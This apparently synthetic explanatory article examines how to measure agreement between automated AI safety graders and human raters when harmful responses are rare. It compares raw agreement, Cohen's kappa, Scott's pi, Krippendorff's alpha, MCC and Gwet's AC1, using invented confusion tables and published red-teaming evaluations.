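# Measuring how well AI safety graders agree with human raters when harmful cases are rare

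## Graders, human labels and the trouble with raw agreement

An automated safety grader is a program that labels a language model's responses. Harm graders label each response as harmful or harmless, and refusal graders label it as a refusal or compliance with the request. Developers run graders over thousands of responses and publish the share with a given label as a measure of how safely a model behaves. Graders make mistakes, so careful users first compare a grader's labels with those human raters gave the same responses, and summarize the comparison in a score. The many scores available for this differ most when one label is rare, which is usually the case in safety testing because most models turn down most harmful requests. If human raters label 5 of 100 responses harmful, a grader that labels all 100 harmless still agrees with them on 95.

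Graders took over from people because of cost. Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to see whether it will produce harmful output, now generates far more text than anyone can read. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of harm graders against 6,642 human labels, describes manual review at that scale as prohibitively expensive. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found human annotation in only 13. Classifiers appeared in 39, language models acting as judges in 35, and simple phrase matching in 14, often in combination.

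A phrase-matching grader searches the response for any of 37 strings, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The list also contains "never" and "is not", so a fully compliant answer that uses either one counts as a refusal. A classifier is a model trained for the labelling task. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, reads the request together with the response and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. A judge is a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict or a score, and if it gives a score, somebody has to pick a cutoff. With one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

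Most papers in this literature (66 of the 76) report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader labels successful. AI companies publish similar measures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests and an over-refusal rate of 0% on benign ones, both without a system prompt. The harmless response rates of the five models in that comparison range from 94.67% to 97.09%, so a grader that wrongly flagged two more responses in every hundred for one of them could account for most of the spread. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative", and many of the responses that its grader flagged on illegal substances discouraged their use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate as its headline figure and warns that scores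 from different cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change between them.

Such rates matter because people act on them. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, lists release decisions among their uses. The choice of grader can change which model looks safer. Wan and colleagues ran one attack on two models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and one author labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's, a difference well within chance. OpenAI's Moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama-3 look more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which suggests the reverse, though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

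Anyone can therefore check a grader on a labelled set, a collection of responses with human labels, before trusting it elsewhere. Ideally half of the responses would be harmful. Collot and colleagues explain that this is seldom the case because nobody knows the labels while assembling the set, harmful responses are costly to find, and throwing away surplus harmless ones wastes labels already paid for. The imbalance can be extreme. For example, one attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and nearly all of them fail.

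### The confusion table

Checking a grader on a labelled set yields four counts, which together form the confusion table. True positives (TP) are harmful responses that the grader flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful responses that it misses. False positives (FP), or false alarms, are harmless responses that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless ones that it passes. "Harmful" here means that the human raters called the response harmful. For a refusal grader, read "refusal" in its place. With N as the total, the basic ratios are these:

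| Ratio | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / N | share of responses that are harmful |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / N | share that the grader calls harmful |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful responses that the grader flags |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | share of harmless responses that it passes |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged responses that are harmful |
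| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity |
| Raw agreement, or accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | share on which grader and human agree |

An invented example shows how these behave. The rare set has 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful. That 5% rate is realistic. In Wan and colleagues' human labels, 48 of 1,040 responses are harmful, and Anthropic's 94.67% leaves 5.33%. The balanced set has 500 harmful responses out of 1,000. Grader A flags many responses, Grader B flags few, and Grader C flags none.

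| Grader and set | TP | FN | FP | TN | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rare | 40 | 10 | 38 | 912 | 0.078 | 0.80 | 0.960 | 0.513 | 0.625 |
| B, rare | 32 | 18 | 8 | 942 | 0.040 | 0.64 | 0.992 | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| C, rare | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| A, balanced | 400 | 100 | 20 | 480 | 0.420 | 0.80 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.870 |

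Grader A has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets because each ratio is calculated within a single class, so the mix of classes doesn't affect it. Its precision, however, is 0.513 on the rare set and 0.952 on the other. The rare set contains 950 harmless responses, and a 4% error rate among them produces nearly as many flags as the whole harmful class does. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) gives a more extreme example from card fraud. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions flagged by a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity are legitimate. F1 also depends on the mix of classes because it is calculated partly from precision. It ignores true negatives, which suits a search engine, where nobody cares how many irrelevant pages were left out, better than it suits a grader whose false alarms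 end up in a published rate.

In practice, some of the table may be missing. To save money, *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that a first automatic grader had flagged. Those labels give the first grader's true and false positives, and so its precision. They don't give its sensitivity, because nobody checked the responses it passed.

### Where raw agreement fails

Raw agreement is the most natural summary of the table and by far the most common in the wider study of classifiers. Hand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 97% of reported results were error rates, which are 1 minus raw agreement. On the rare set, Grader A scores 0.952, Grader B 0.974 and Grader C 0.950. Grader C finds none of the 50 harmful responses, yet it scores only 0.002 lower than Grader A, which finds 40.

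The reason is that raw agreement is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with the class shares as weights:

raw agreement = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At 5% prevalence, specificity has 95% of the weight in raw agreement, and Grader C has perfect specificity because it never flags anything. If another grader has TP correct flags, FP false alarms and TN harmless responses correctly left unflagged, it agrees with the humans on TP + TN responses, while C agrees with them on all the harmless ones, TN + FP. The difference is TP − FP, so a grader has higher raw agreement than C only if more than half of its flags are correct, however many harmful responses it finds. Grader A has 40 correct flags and 38 false alarms, so two more false alarms would tie it with C.

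On the balanced set, C's raw agreement drops to 0.500, as it should. A's also drops, from 0.952 to 0.880, even though its error rates are unchanged. A reader who saw A's two figures in separate papers would probably conclude that they described different graders.

The same problem occurs with real data. Wan and colleagues report misses and false alarms for each of the eight graders they compared, which is enough to rebuild the full tables. They also tried a toxicity classifier but dropped it because it flagged only three of the 1,040 responses and none of the 48 harmful ones. It still agrees with the human labels on 989 responses, or 95.1%, and labelling every response harmless would give 95.4%. OpenAI Moderation finds 13 of the 48 harmful responses but agrees with the human labels on only 92.3% of all responses, so a ranking by raw agreement would place it below the toxicity classifier.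 The other seven graders all have raw agreement between 96.7% and 98.4%, although their sensitivity ranges from 56% (the HarmBench classifier) to 94% (Llama Guard 3).

### Correcting for chance

The usual remedy is to ask how much agreement a labeller would reach without any ability to tell harmful from harmless, and to give credit only for what lies above that. Nearly all such corrections share one form:

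corrected score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

For raw agreement the maximum is 1. A perfect grader then scores 1, a grader that does no better than chance scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. The dispute is over what "expected" should mean. It depends on a null model, an assumption about how labelling "by chance" would work, and there is no neutral choice. Hand and colleagues, following earlier work by Megahed and colleagues, list three baselines: labels from a fair coin, random labels in the same proportions as the true classes, and the commoner label for every item. Applied to the rare set, they give:

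| Null model | Expected agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.500 | 0.904 | 0.948 | 0.900 |
| Random, in the true proportions | 0.905 | 0.495 | 0.726 | 0.474 |
| Always the commoner label | 0.950 | 0.040 | 0.480 | 0 |

Grader A scores 0.90, 0.49 or 0.04 on the same four counts, depending on the baseline. The fair coin corrects almost nothing. Random labels in the true proportions still leave Grader C with a score of nearly 0.5, though they sound like a more sensible baseline. A labeller that flags 5% of responses at random mostly flags harmless ones, so it agrees less often than a labeller that never flags. Only the last baseline gives C a zero, but it also reduces A's score to 0.04.

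The three graders rank in the same order in every row because each baseline gives a single expected value for the whole labelled set, and subtracting a constant and rescaling cannot change the order. A correction of raw agreement can change the ranking on one labelled set only if its expected term varies from grader to grader. The expected term in Cohen's kappa does vary, because it depends on the grader's flag rate as well as the prevalence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, count kappa among the statistics that papers on model judges commonly report.

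### Choosing a grader and vouching for a rate

People use agreement scores both to choose between graders and to judge how accurate a published flag rate is, and much of the argument over measures comes from confusing the two. Someone choosing between graders has several candidates and one labelled set, and needs only to rank the candidates correctly. Someone who has already picked a grader and published its flag rate on a large benchmark without human labels needs the score's actual value, to estimate how far that rate may be from the true prevalence.

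Which grader ranks higher should depend partly on how serious each kind of error is. Grader A catches eight harmful responses that B misses, but raises 30 more false alarms. Raw agreement counts the two errors equally, so it ranks B higher. A is the better grader if a miss is more than 3.75 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand and colleagues argue that in most problems one kind of error is more serious than the other, so equal weighting needs justification.

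The error in a published harm rate depends on the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of missed harmful responses. Grader A overstates the rate on the rare set, reporting 7.8% when the true rate is 5%, but understates it on the balanced set, reporting 42% when the true rate is 50%. The two kinds of error can also cancel. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one judge missed 16 harmful responses and raised 16 false alarms, so it flagged 48 of 1,040 responses, the same number as the human annotator, although a third of its flags were wrong. Its errors may well not cancel on another set.

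*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows how easily even a careful validation can go wrong. Every harm rate in the paper comes from a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. Two authors labelled 200 responses without seeing which model had produced them, and the judge agreed with their final labels on 93%. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were unsafe responses that the judge had passed, so the paper calls its harm rates mild underestimates for every method. That is true on the labelled set, where the judge flagged 100 responses and the humans flagged 112. But 56% of that set was unsafe. With the same error rates, a model that gave unsafe answers 5% of the time would get a reported rate of about 5.5%, a slight overestimate, because the judge's false alarms (one in 88 safe responses) matter much more when almost every response is safe. One false alarm is too little evidence to estimate that error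 rate well, so the true bias at low prevalence could go in either direction, and the 93% agreement doesn't show which.

Researchers disagree about how to compare graders with human raters. Defenders of kappa compute chance agreement from each rater's own label rates, while advocates of coefficients such as Gwet's AC1 want a chance term that shrinks as one class becomes rare. Others use the adjusted Rand index and adjusted mutual information, which come from work on comparing clusterings. Collot and colleagues would drop the chance correction and rank graders by balanced accuracy, a rescaling of Youden's J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead corrects the published rate using the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Most of these proposals rely on the human labels being correct, which is open to doubt.

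## The case for kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement between two raters for the agreement they would reach if each assigned labels at their usual rate without reading the responses. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 for two people sorting the same items into categories, and it is probably still the best-known score of its kind. Its defenders see no reason to treat an AI grader differently from a second person, because a human label is a judgement too. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used a model to look for persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in voice conversations, accordingly describes its human coding as "an informed reference standard", not objective truth.

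Sensitivity and specificity require treating one rater's labels as correct. Kappa treats both raters alike, so it can measure agreement between any two raters, human or model, on the same scale. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa between each model and the human consensus ranged from 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini, while kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. Gemini therefore agreed more with the human consensus than with either of the other models.

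Kappa between human raters also shows how much agreement is realistic for a grader. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of refusals that draw on psychology, reports that two human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.20 with each other on whether a refusal was psychologically grounded, so one judge's kappa of 0.15 with the human labels was close to the human level. The annotators reached 0.85 on whether the response was a refusal at all, and a grader with a kappa of 0.15 on that question would be useless.

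A judge's agreement with people can be fairly compared with people's agreement with each other only if both are measured on the same responses. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), two people labeled 300 responses, and their kappa was 0.80 on whether the model had complied with a harmful request. The automatic judge's kappa against the human consensus was 0.90. But that figure comes from 97 responses, and the consensus leaves out every response on which the two people couldn't agree, so it doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a person.

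### One correction, several null models

Kappa uses the general correction formula with a maximum of 1, and what sets it apart is the null model. Suppose someone writes Grader A's 1,000 labels for the rare set on cards, 78 of them flags, and shuffles the cards. On average 5% of the flags (3.9) would land on harmful responses, and 95% of the 922 passes (875.9) on harmless ones. A would then agree with the humans on 879.8 responses by luck. In general:

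expected agreement = prevalence × flag rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − flag rate)

Grader A actually agrees on 952 responses, 72.2 more than expected by chance. The most it could exceed chance by is 120.2, so its kappa is 72.2 / 120.2, or 0.601. Grader C never flags anything, so shuffling changes nothing. Its expected agreement therefore equals its actual agreement, and its kappa is 0.

Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, show how several familiar coefficients follow from the same formula with a different null model or maximum. Shuffling the labels gives kappa, as does a model in which grader and human draw labels independently, each at their own rate. If both instead draw at the average of the two rates, the result is Scott's pi. For Grader A the average rate is 6.4%, so expected agreement is 0.064² + 0.936² = 0.8802, and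 pi is 0.599. Using the average raises expected agreement by half the squared difference between flag rate and prevalence, so pi is never higher than kappa, and the two are equal when the rates match.

Fleiss's kappa extends the single pool to any number of raters. For each response, one works out the share of pairs of raters who agree, averages that over all responses, and compares it with the chance that two labels from the pool match. With two raters this is Scott's pi, despite the name. Krippendorff's alpha differs only in drawing the two labels without replacement, so that no label can match itself. Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation for R raters and N responses:

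alpha = Fleiss's kappa + (1 − Fleiss's kappa) / (N × R)

| Coefficient | Null model | A, rare | B, rare | C, rare | A, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | each rater keeps their own label rate | 0.601 | 0.698 | 0 | 0.760 |
| Scott's pi, or Fleiss's kappa for two raters | both draw from one pool | 0.599 | 0.697 | −0.026 | 0.758 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | one pool, without replacement | 0.600 | 0.698 | −0.025 | 0.759 |

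Cohen's null model suits a grader better because a grader and a human need not have the same label rate, whereas pooling their rates makes sense for interchangeable annotators. Lippitt and colleagues add that kappa averages exactly zero under its own null model, because shuffling leaves both label rates fixed. Pi does not quite average zero under its own, because each random draw changes the pooled rate used to compute its expected agreement. This matters little with 1,000 responses.

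The choice of maximum matters more. Since A flags 78 responses and the humans called only 50 harmful, they couldn't agree on every response, and A's kappa couldn't exceed 0.767. Cohen also considered dividing kappa by its highest attainable value. That raises A to 0.783 and B to 0.789, which almost erases the difference between them. It also removes the penalty for flagging too many or too few responses, which makes little sense if the aim is to publish a flag rate.

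*On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance* (Warrens, 2008) may offer the best mathematical argument for kappa. Warrens lists ten coefficients for two-class tables, including raw agreement and F1, and proves that all ten become identical after correction for chance, whatever expected agreement one chooses. With Cohen's choice, they all become kappa. For example, Grader A's F1 on the rare set is 0.625, and shuffled labels would average an F1 of 0.061. Correcting for chance gives (0.625 − 0.061) / (1 − 0.061) = 0.601, the same as the grader's kappa. So people who agree on the null model don't need to settle whether true negatives should count.

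### A constant baseline and its price

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, say that a measure has a constant baseline if random labels get the same average score whatever share of items they put in each class. (They exclude labellers that put everything in one class.) Random graders on the rare set show why this is desirable:

| Share flagged at random | Average raw agreement | Average F1 | Average kappa |
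|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.941 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0 |

When harmful cases are rare, a grader that flags responses at random gets a higher raw agreement if it flags few of them, and a higher F1 if it flags many. Of the measures that Gösgens and colleagues examined, kappa, MCC and balanced accuracy have a constant baseline, meaning that a random grader's expected score is the same however often it flags. Raw agreement, F1 and the Jaccard index (true positives as a share of all responses that the grader or the human rater called harmful) lack this property.

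This property of kappa also helps with real graders. The toxicity classifier that Wan and colleagues dropped found none of the harmful responses, yet its raw agreement with human raters was higher than OpenAI Moderation's. Kappa calculated from the same counts reverses the order, giving the classifier −0.01 and OpenAI Moderation 0.21.

Measures that share a constant baseline can still rank graders differently, because the baseline fixes only one point on the scale. Gösgens and colleagues compared six cutoffs for a rain forecasting model at the Russian company Yandex, which is much like choosing the score at which a judge's verdict counts as "harmful". Kappa disagreed with balanced accuracy about which of two cutoffs was better in 58.9% of comparisons, and with raw agreement in 37.5%.

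Gösgens and colleagues prove that a two-class measure with a constant baseline must lack at least one of two other desirable properties. The first is monotonicity, which means that correcting a single wrong label always raises the score. The second is the distance property, which means that some linear rescaling turns the measure into a true distance, for which going directly from one labelling to another is never longer than going through a third. One minus raw agreement is such a distance.

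The proof is short. Take n responses, one of them harmful, and scale the measure so that a perfect grader scores 1. Let m be the score for flagging one harmless response and nothing else, m′ the score for flagging two harmless responses, and h the score for flagging the harmful response along with one harmless one. A grader that flags one response at random scores 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise m. A grader that flags two scores h with probability 2/n and otherwise m′. A constant baseline makes the two averages equal, so:

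1 + (n − 1)m = 2h + (n − 2)m′

Suppose one labelling flags only the harmful response, a second flags only a particular harmless response, and a third flags both. The first two are 1 − m apart, and each is 1 − h from the third. If these are distances, 1 − m can't exceed 2(1 − h), so 2h − 1 is at most m. Substituting this into the equation gives m ≤ m′. A grader with two false alarms would then score at least as well as a grader with one, which violates monotonicity.

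Kappa lacks the distance property, so it can mislead when human labels contain mistakes. Suppose only response X out of 1,000 is truly harmful, the human rater labels both X and Y harmful, and the grader flags only Y. The human's kappa is 0.67 with both the truth and the grader, but the grader's kappa with the truth is slightly below zero. Raw agreement doesn't have this problem, because the grader's errors can't outnumber its disagreements with the human plus the human's errors.

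Gösgens and colleagues also fault kappa for having no fixed minimum, which is one reason they prefer MCC for two classes. A grader that got every response wrong would score −1 on the balanced set but only −0.105 on the rare set. This is a small complaint, because few graders do worse than chance.

### MCC and its other names

The Matthews correlation coefficient comes from a 1975 paper on predicting protein structure. If harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0, it is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones:

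MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TP + FP)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC is 0.618 for Grader A and 0.702 for Grader B on the rare set, and 0.770 for Grader A on the balanced set. For Grader C, the formula divides zero by zero because C's labels never vary. Rao and Callison-Burch advise authors to mark such cases as not available and give the counts. MCC can also serve as a guide to statistical power.

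Rao and Callison-Burch show that MCC has at least four other names when there are only two classes. One is the phi coefficient, which has the same formula. Another is Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. With only two labels, all responses with the same label share a rank, so ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers and leaves the correlation unchanged.

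Kendall's tau-b looks more different because it compares pairs of responses. A true positive paired with a true negative is concordant, since both raters call the same one of the two harmful. A miss paired with a false alarm is discordant. Grader A has 40 × 912 = 36,480 concordant pairs on the rare set and 10 × 38 = 380 discordant ones. Tau-b takes the difference between these counts and divides it by the geometric mean of the number of pairs in which each rater gives the two responses different labels, which is 47,500 for the humans and 71,916 for A. The result is again 0.618. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model judges and warn that listing several of these coefficients for yes-or-no labels repeats one number but looks like corroboration.

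Kappa is a different number, though a close relative. Write a for prevalence × (1 − flag rate) and b for flag rate × (1 − prevalence). MCC divides by the geometric mean of a and b, and kappa divides the same numerator by their arithmetic mean, which is never smaller. Hence:

kappa = MCC × 2√(ab) / (a + b)

Kappa equals MCC when the grader's flag rate equals prevalence, and it falls further below MCC as the two rates move apart. Grader A's kappa is 0.97 times its MCC. A grader that flagged 20% of the rare set would have a kappa about a quarter lower than its MCC. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend kappa alongside raw agreement for this reason, and use the gap between kappa and MCC to measure how far the grader's flag rate has drifted from the human one. This measure is indirect, since anyone who has the confusion table can compare the two rates directly and see which is higher. You can't tell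 which is higher from either coefficient, because swapping the misses and the false alarms leaves both unchanged. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want authors to publish the table as well.

### How much raw agreement flatters graders

Two studies from 2026 tested many models and concluded that raw agreement makes them look better than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on three benchmarks, mostly by asking which of two answers was better. Raw agreement exceeded kappa for every judge on every benchmark. The average gap was 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, about 24 on JudgeBench, where the labels mark the correct answer, and about 10 on RewardBench.

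Kappa is lower than raw agreement whenever a judge makes mistakes and chance agreement is above zero, so every judge shows a gap. With two equally common labels, the gap equals the error rate. The size of the gap could still be informative, but Norman and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit the MT-Bench figures. The best judge there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or about 0.69. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to labels balanced between "A", "B" and "tie", and put chance agreement at about a third. But balanced labels keep chance agreement low, and a third would make kappa 0.77. Even two balanced classes would give chance agreement of only 0.50 and a kappa of 0.70. To reach 0.69 with two labels, both raters would have to use the same one about 81% of the time.

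A more likely cause is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Raw agreement leaves out every pair that the humans called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of 0.67 over all pairs. Gemini would reach 0.67 if about a fifth of the pairs were ties and it agreed with the humans on none of them. Only about half of the gap would then come from the correction for chance.

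JudgeBench gives cleaner evidence. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the benchmark's labels on 66.4% of items, but its kappa was 0.283 because guessing would have matched about half of the labels.

The other study, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), concerns safety directly. It had six models judge responses in six languages on questions such as whether the response was safe and whether it was a refusal. Some requests concerned violence and other overt harms, and others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The study had no human labels, so it measures how well the judges agree with each other and with themselves, but not whether they are correct.

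| Question (English responses) | Type of request | Raw agreement among judges | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a refusal? | Overt harm | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is it a refusal? | Advice and decisions | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Is it safe? | Overt harm | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it safe? | Advice and decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |

The bottom row is the best argument for a correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges called most of them safe. From the 73.8% agreement alone, a reader would think the judges differed only occasionally. Five judges who always answered "safe" and one who always answered "unsafe" would still agree in 10 of their 15 pairings, despite having no common standard.

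The refusal figures for advice and decisions are harder to interpret because hardly any of those responses were refusals. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Command-A's verdicts on the same 300 responses across the six languages, its refusal verdicts matched 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00. A single stray "refusal" among the 1,800 verdicts would produce both numbers, so this alpha is almost no evidence about the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recognize that a dominant label can depress alpha and kappa in this way, and recommend reporting raw agreement as well.

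### The two paradoxes

In their 1990 paper *High agreement but low kappa*, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti pointed out that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa if one label dominates. Grader A's raw agreement is higher on the rare set than on the balanced set (0.952 against 0.880), but its kappa is lower (0.601 against 0.760). With the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be 0.41 at a prevalence of 2% and 0.27 at 1%, while its raw agreement would rise slightly, to 0.958 at 1%.

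Their other paradox is that, for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when the two raters use the labels at different rates. For example, two more graders could each make 60 mistakes on the rare set. One misses 30 harmful responses and raises 30 false alarms, so it flags 50 responses, as the humans did, and has a kappa of 0.37. The other misses 5 and raises 55 false alarms, so it flags 100 responses, twice as many as the humans did, and has a kappa of 0.57.

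This second result is much less troubling than it looks. The grader with the higher kappa finds 45 of the 50 harmful responses and the other finds only 20, a difference that raw agreement hides. Most people choosing a grader would want the one that finds 45. Kappa doesn't measure how accurate a grader's overall flag rate is, and someone who meant to publish that rate for similar responses would do better with the other grader, which would report 5% instead of 10%.

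The more serious objection is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high, a problem researchers often run into. In *The AI's Poker Face*, kappa was sometimes zero, undefined or negative for persuasion techniques that appeared in nearly every conversation, although the human coder and the model mostly agreed. The paper relies on raw agreement instead for the codes where kappa failed. For sycophancy, kappa was 0.64 with 94.7% agreement. Bosco and Srinivasan had two raters judge whether each response was coherent text. The raters agreed on 85.2% of responses, but kappa was only 0.24, and the paper similarly calls kappa uninformative for such a skewed variable.

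That seems too quick, because the low kappa was a fair warning about the incoherent label. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 0.81. With some 300 responses, this means the raters agreed that roughly 10 were incoherent and disagreed on about 44, so when one rater thought a response was incoherent, the other usually did not. Bosco and Srinivasan in effect heeded the warning by using coherence only as a coarse screen and publishing no rate for it.

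One reply to the paradox is to report agreement on each label separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein themselves proposed in a companion paper. Positive agreement is the same as F1, and negative agreement uses the same formula with TN in place of TP. In the coherence example, agreement is about 0.92 on the coherent label and about 0.3 on the incoherent one, which is far clearer than a kappa of 0.24. On the rare set, Grader A has positive agreement of 0.625 and Grader C has 0, while both have negative agreement of 0.974. The drawback is that two numbers don't rank a pair of graders when each is better on a different label.

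Kappa's defenders go further and argue that rare labels are harder to apply reliably, so the score should fall. Grader A's precision, for example, is far lower on the rare set than on the balanced set. A larger share of its flags are therefore wrong, which matters to anyone who acts on individual flags by sending them to a reviewer or blocking the response, so kappa should be lower on the rare set. Advocates of AC1 reject this argument and change how chance agreement is calculated instead.

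The reply is sound, but it means that kappa depends on both the grader and the labelled set. Comparing kappas from sets with different prevalence therefore can't show which grader is better. The usual verbal labels, such as "substantial" for values above 0.60, also don't have a consistent meaning across labelled sets.

Rare labels also make kappa imprecise, because it depends heavily on the few responses with those labels. Even with 1,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval for Grader A on the rare set runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, checked its judge on 73 responses, 9 of them positive, and got an interval for kappa from 0.42 to 1.00. *PsychoSafe* reports 96% raw agreement in two comparisons, with a kappa of 0.65 in one and 0.48 in the other. Among 50 responses, 96% agreement means two disagreements, and if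 both raters had given the rare label to one more response, kappa would rise from 0.48 to 0.65.

Researchers often reduce the imprecision by adding examples of the rare label, but this also changes kappa. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) checked a model's coding of 100 chatbot replies to users with suicidal thoughts, and analysed a behaviour only if kappa between the model and a human coder exceeded 0.60. The excluded codes included ones with kappas of 0.54 and 0.28. But as the paper acknowledges, the 100 replies contained more of the rare behaviours than ordinary conversations would, so a code that passed might have failed on a representative sample. Grader A would easily pass the same test on the balanced set, barely pass it on the rare set, and fail it at a prevalence of 2%.

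## The case for coefficients built for skewed labels

Critics of kappa think it attributes far too much agreement to chance when one label dominates. For Grader A on the rare set, kappa's expected agreement is 0.88, which implies that chance could explain 880 of the 952 labels on which the grader and humans agree. But most harmless responses are obviously harmless, and a rater who labels a cake recipe harmless isn't guessing. Some critics therefore fix expected agreement at one half, while others let it shrink as one label becomes rare.

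### The prevalence-adjusted kappa

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa in 1993. It is ordinary kappa calculated on an evened-out confusion table. Averaging TP and TN removes the effect of prevalence, and averaging FP and FN removes any difference between the two raters' label rates. For Grader A on the rare set, this puts 476 responses in each cell where the raters agree and 24 in each cell where they don't. Both raters now use each label half of the time, so expected agreement is 0.5 and the formula reduces to:

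prevalence-adjusted kappa = (raw agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × raw agreement − 1

Brennan and Prediger had reached the same result for two labels in 1981. They objected that kappa's null model holds each rater's label totals fixed. That assumption suits raters who must put a set number of items in each class, but a grader can flag any number of responses. When totals are not fixed, Brennan and Prediger set the chance term at 1/k, where k is the number of labels. Xie (2013), in *Agree or Disagree?*, traces this formula to a 1954 paper and notes that at least five later coefficients are equivalent to it.

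A chance term of 1/k depends on how many labels the instructions offer, even if raters never use some of them. Adding an "unclear" label that neither rater chose would raise Grader A's score from 0.904 to 0.928. A more basic problem is that with two labels the coefficient, like the fair-coin baseline, is raw agreement on a different scale, so it always ranks graders as raw agreement does. Brennan and Prediger did not recommend 1/k for every purpose, and for checking labels against a trusted criterion they also suggested using the share of the criterion's most common label as the chance term. That would lower Grader C's score from 0.900 to zero.

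### Guessing only on hard items

The statistician Kilem Gwet kept the correction for luck but changed the assumption about when raters agree by luck. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) assumes that a rater labels easy items correctly and flips a fair coin on hard ones. Two raters can then agree by luck only on items where at least one of them flipped a coin, and they agree on half of those items on average. If researchers could identify these lucky agreements, they could remove them and calculate how often the raters agree on the remaining items. Gwet's later handbook chapter, *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, defines this rate as the quantity that AC1 estimates.

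Nobody can see which labels were guesses, so Gwet estimates their number from how evenly the labels divide. Coin flips would put half of the items in each class, so Gwet treats an even division as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided one as a sign of little. Let q be the mean of the two raters' harmful rates, here the prevalence and the flag rate. The variance of a label is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. Gwet divides the variance by that maximum and takes the result, 4q(1 − q), as the probability that an item involved guessing. Half of those items end in agreement, so the chance term is 2q(1 − q):

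AC1 = (raw agreement − 2q(1 − q)) / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

For Grader A on the rare set, q is 0.064 and the chance term is 0.120, which gives an AC1 of 0.945.

Xie's formulas make the contrast with kappa clear. Let P be the prevalence-adjusted kappa and d the gap between the average shares of the two labels, which is 0.936 − 0.064 = 0.872 for Grader A. Then:

AC1 = (P + d²) / (1 + d²)

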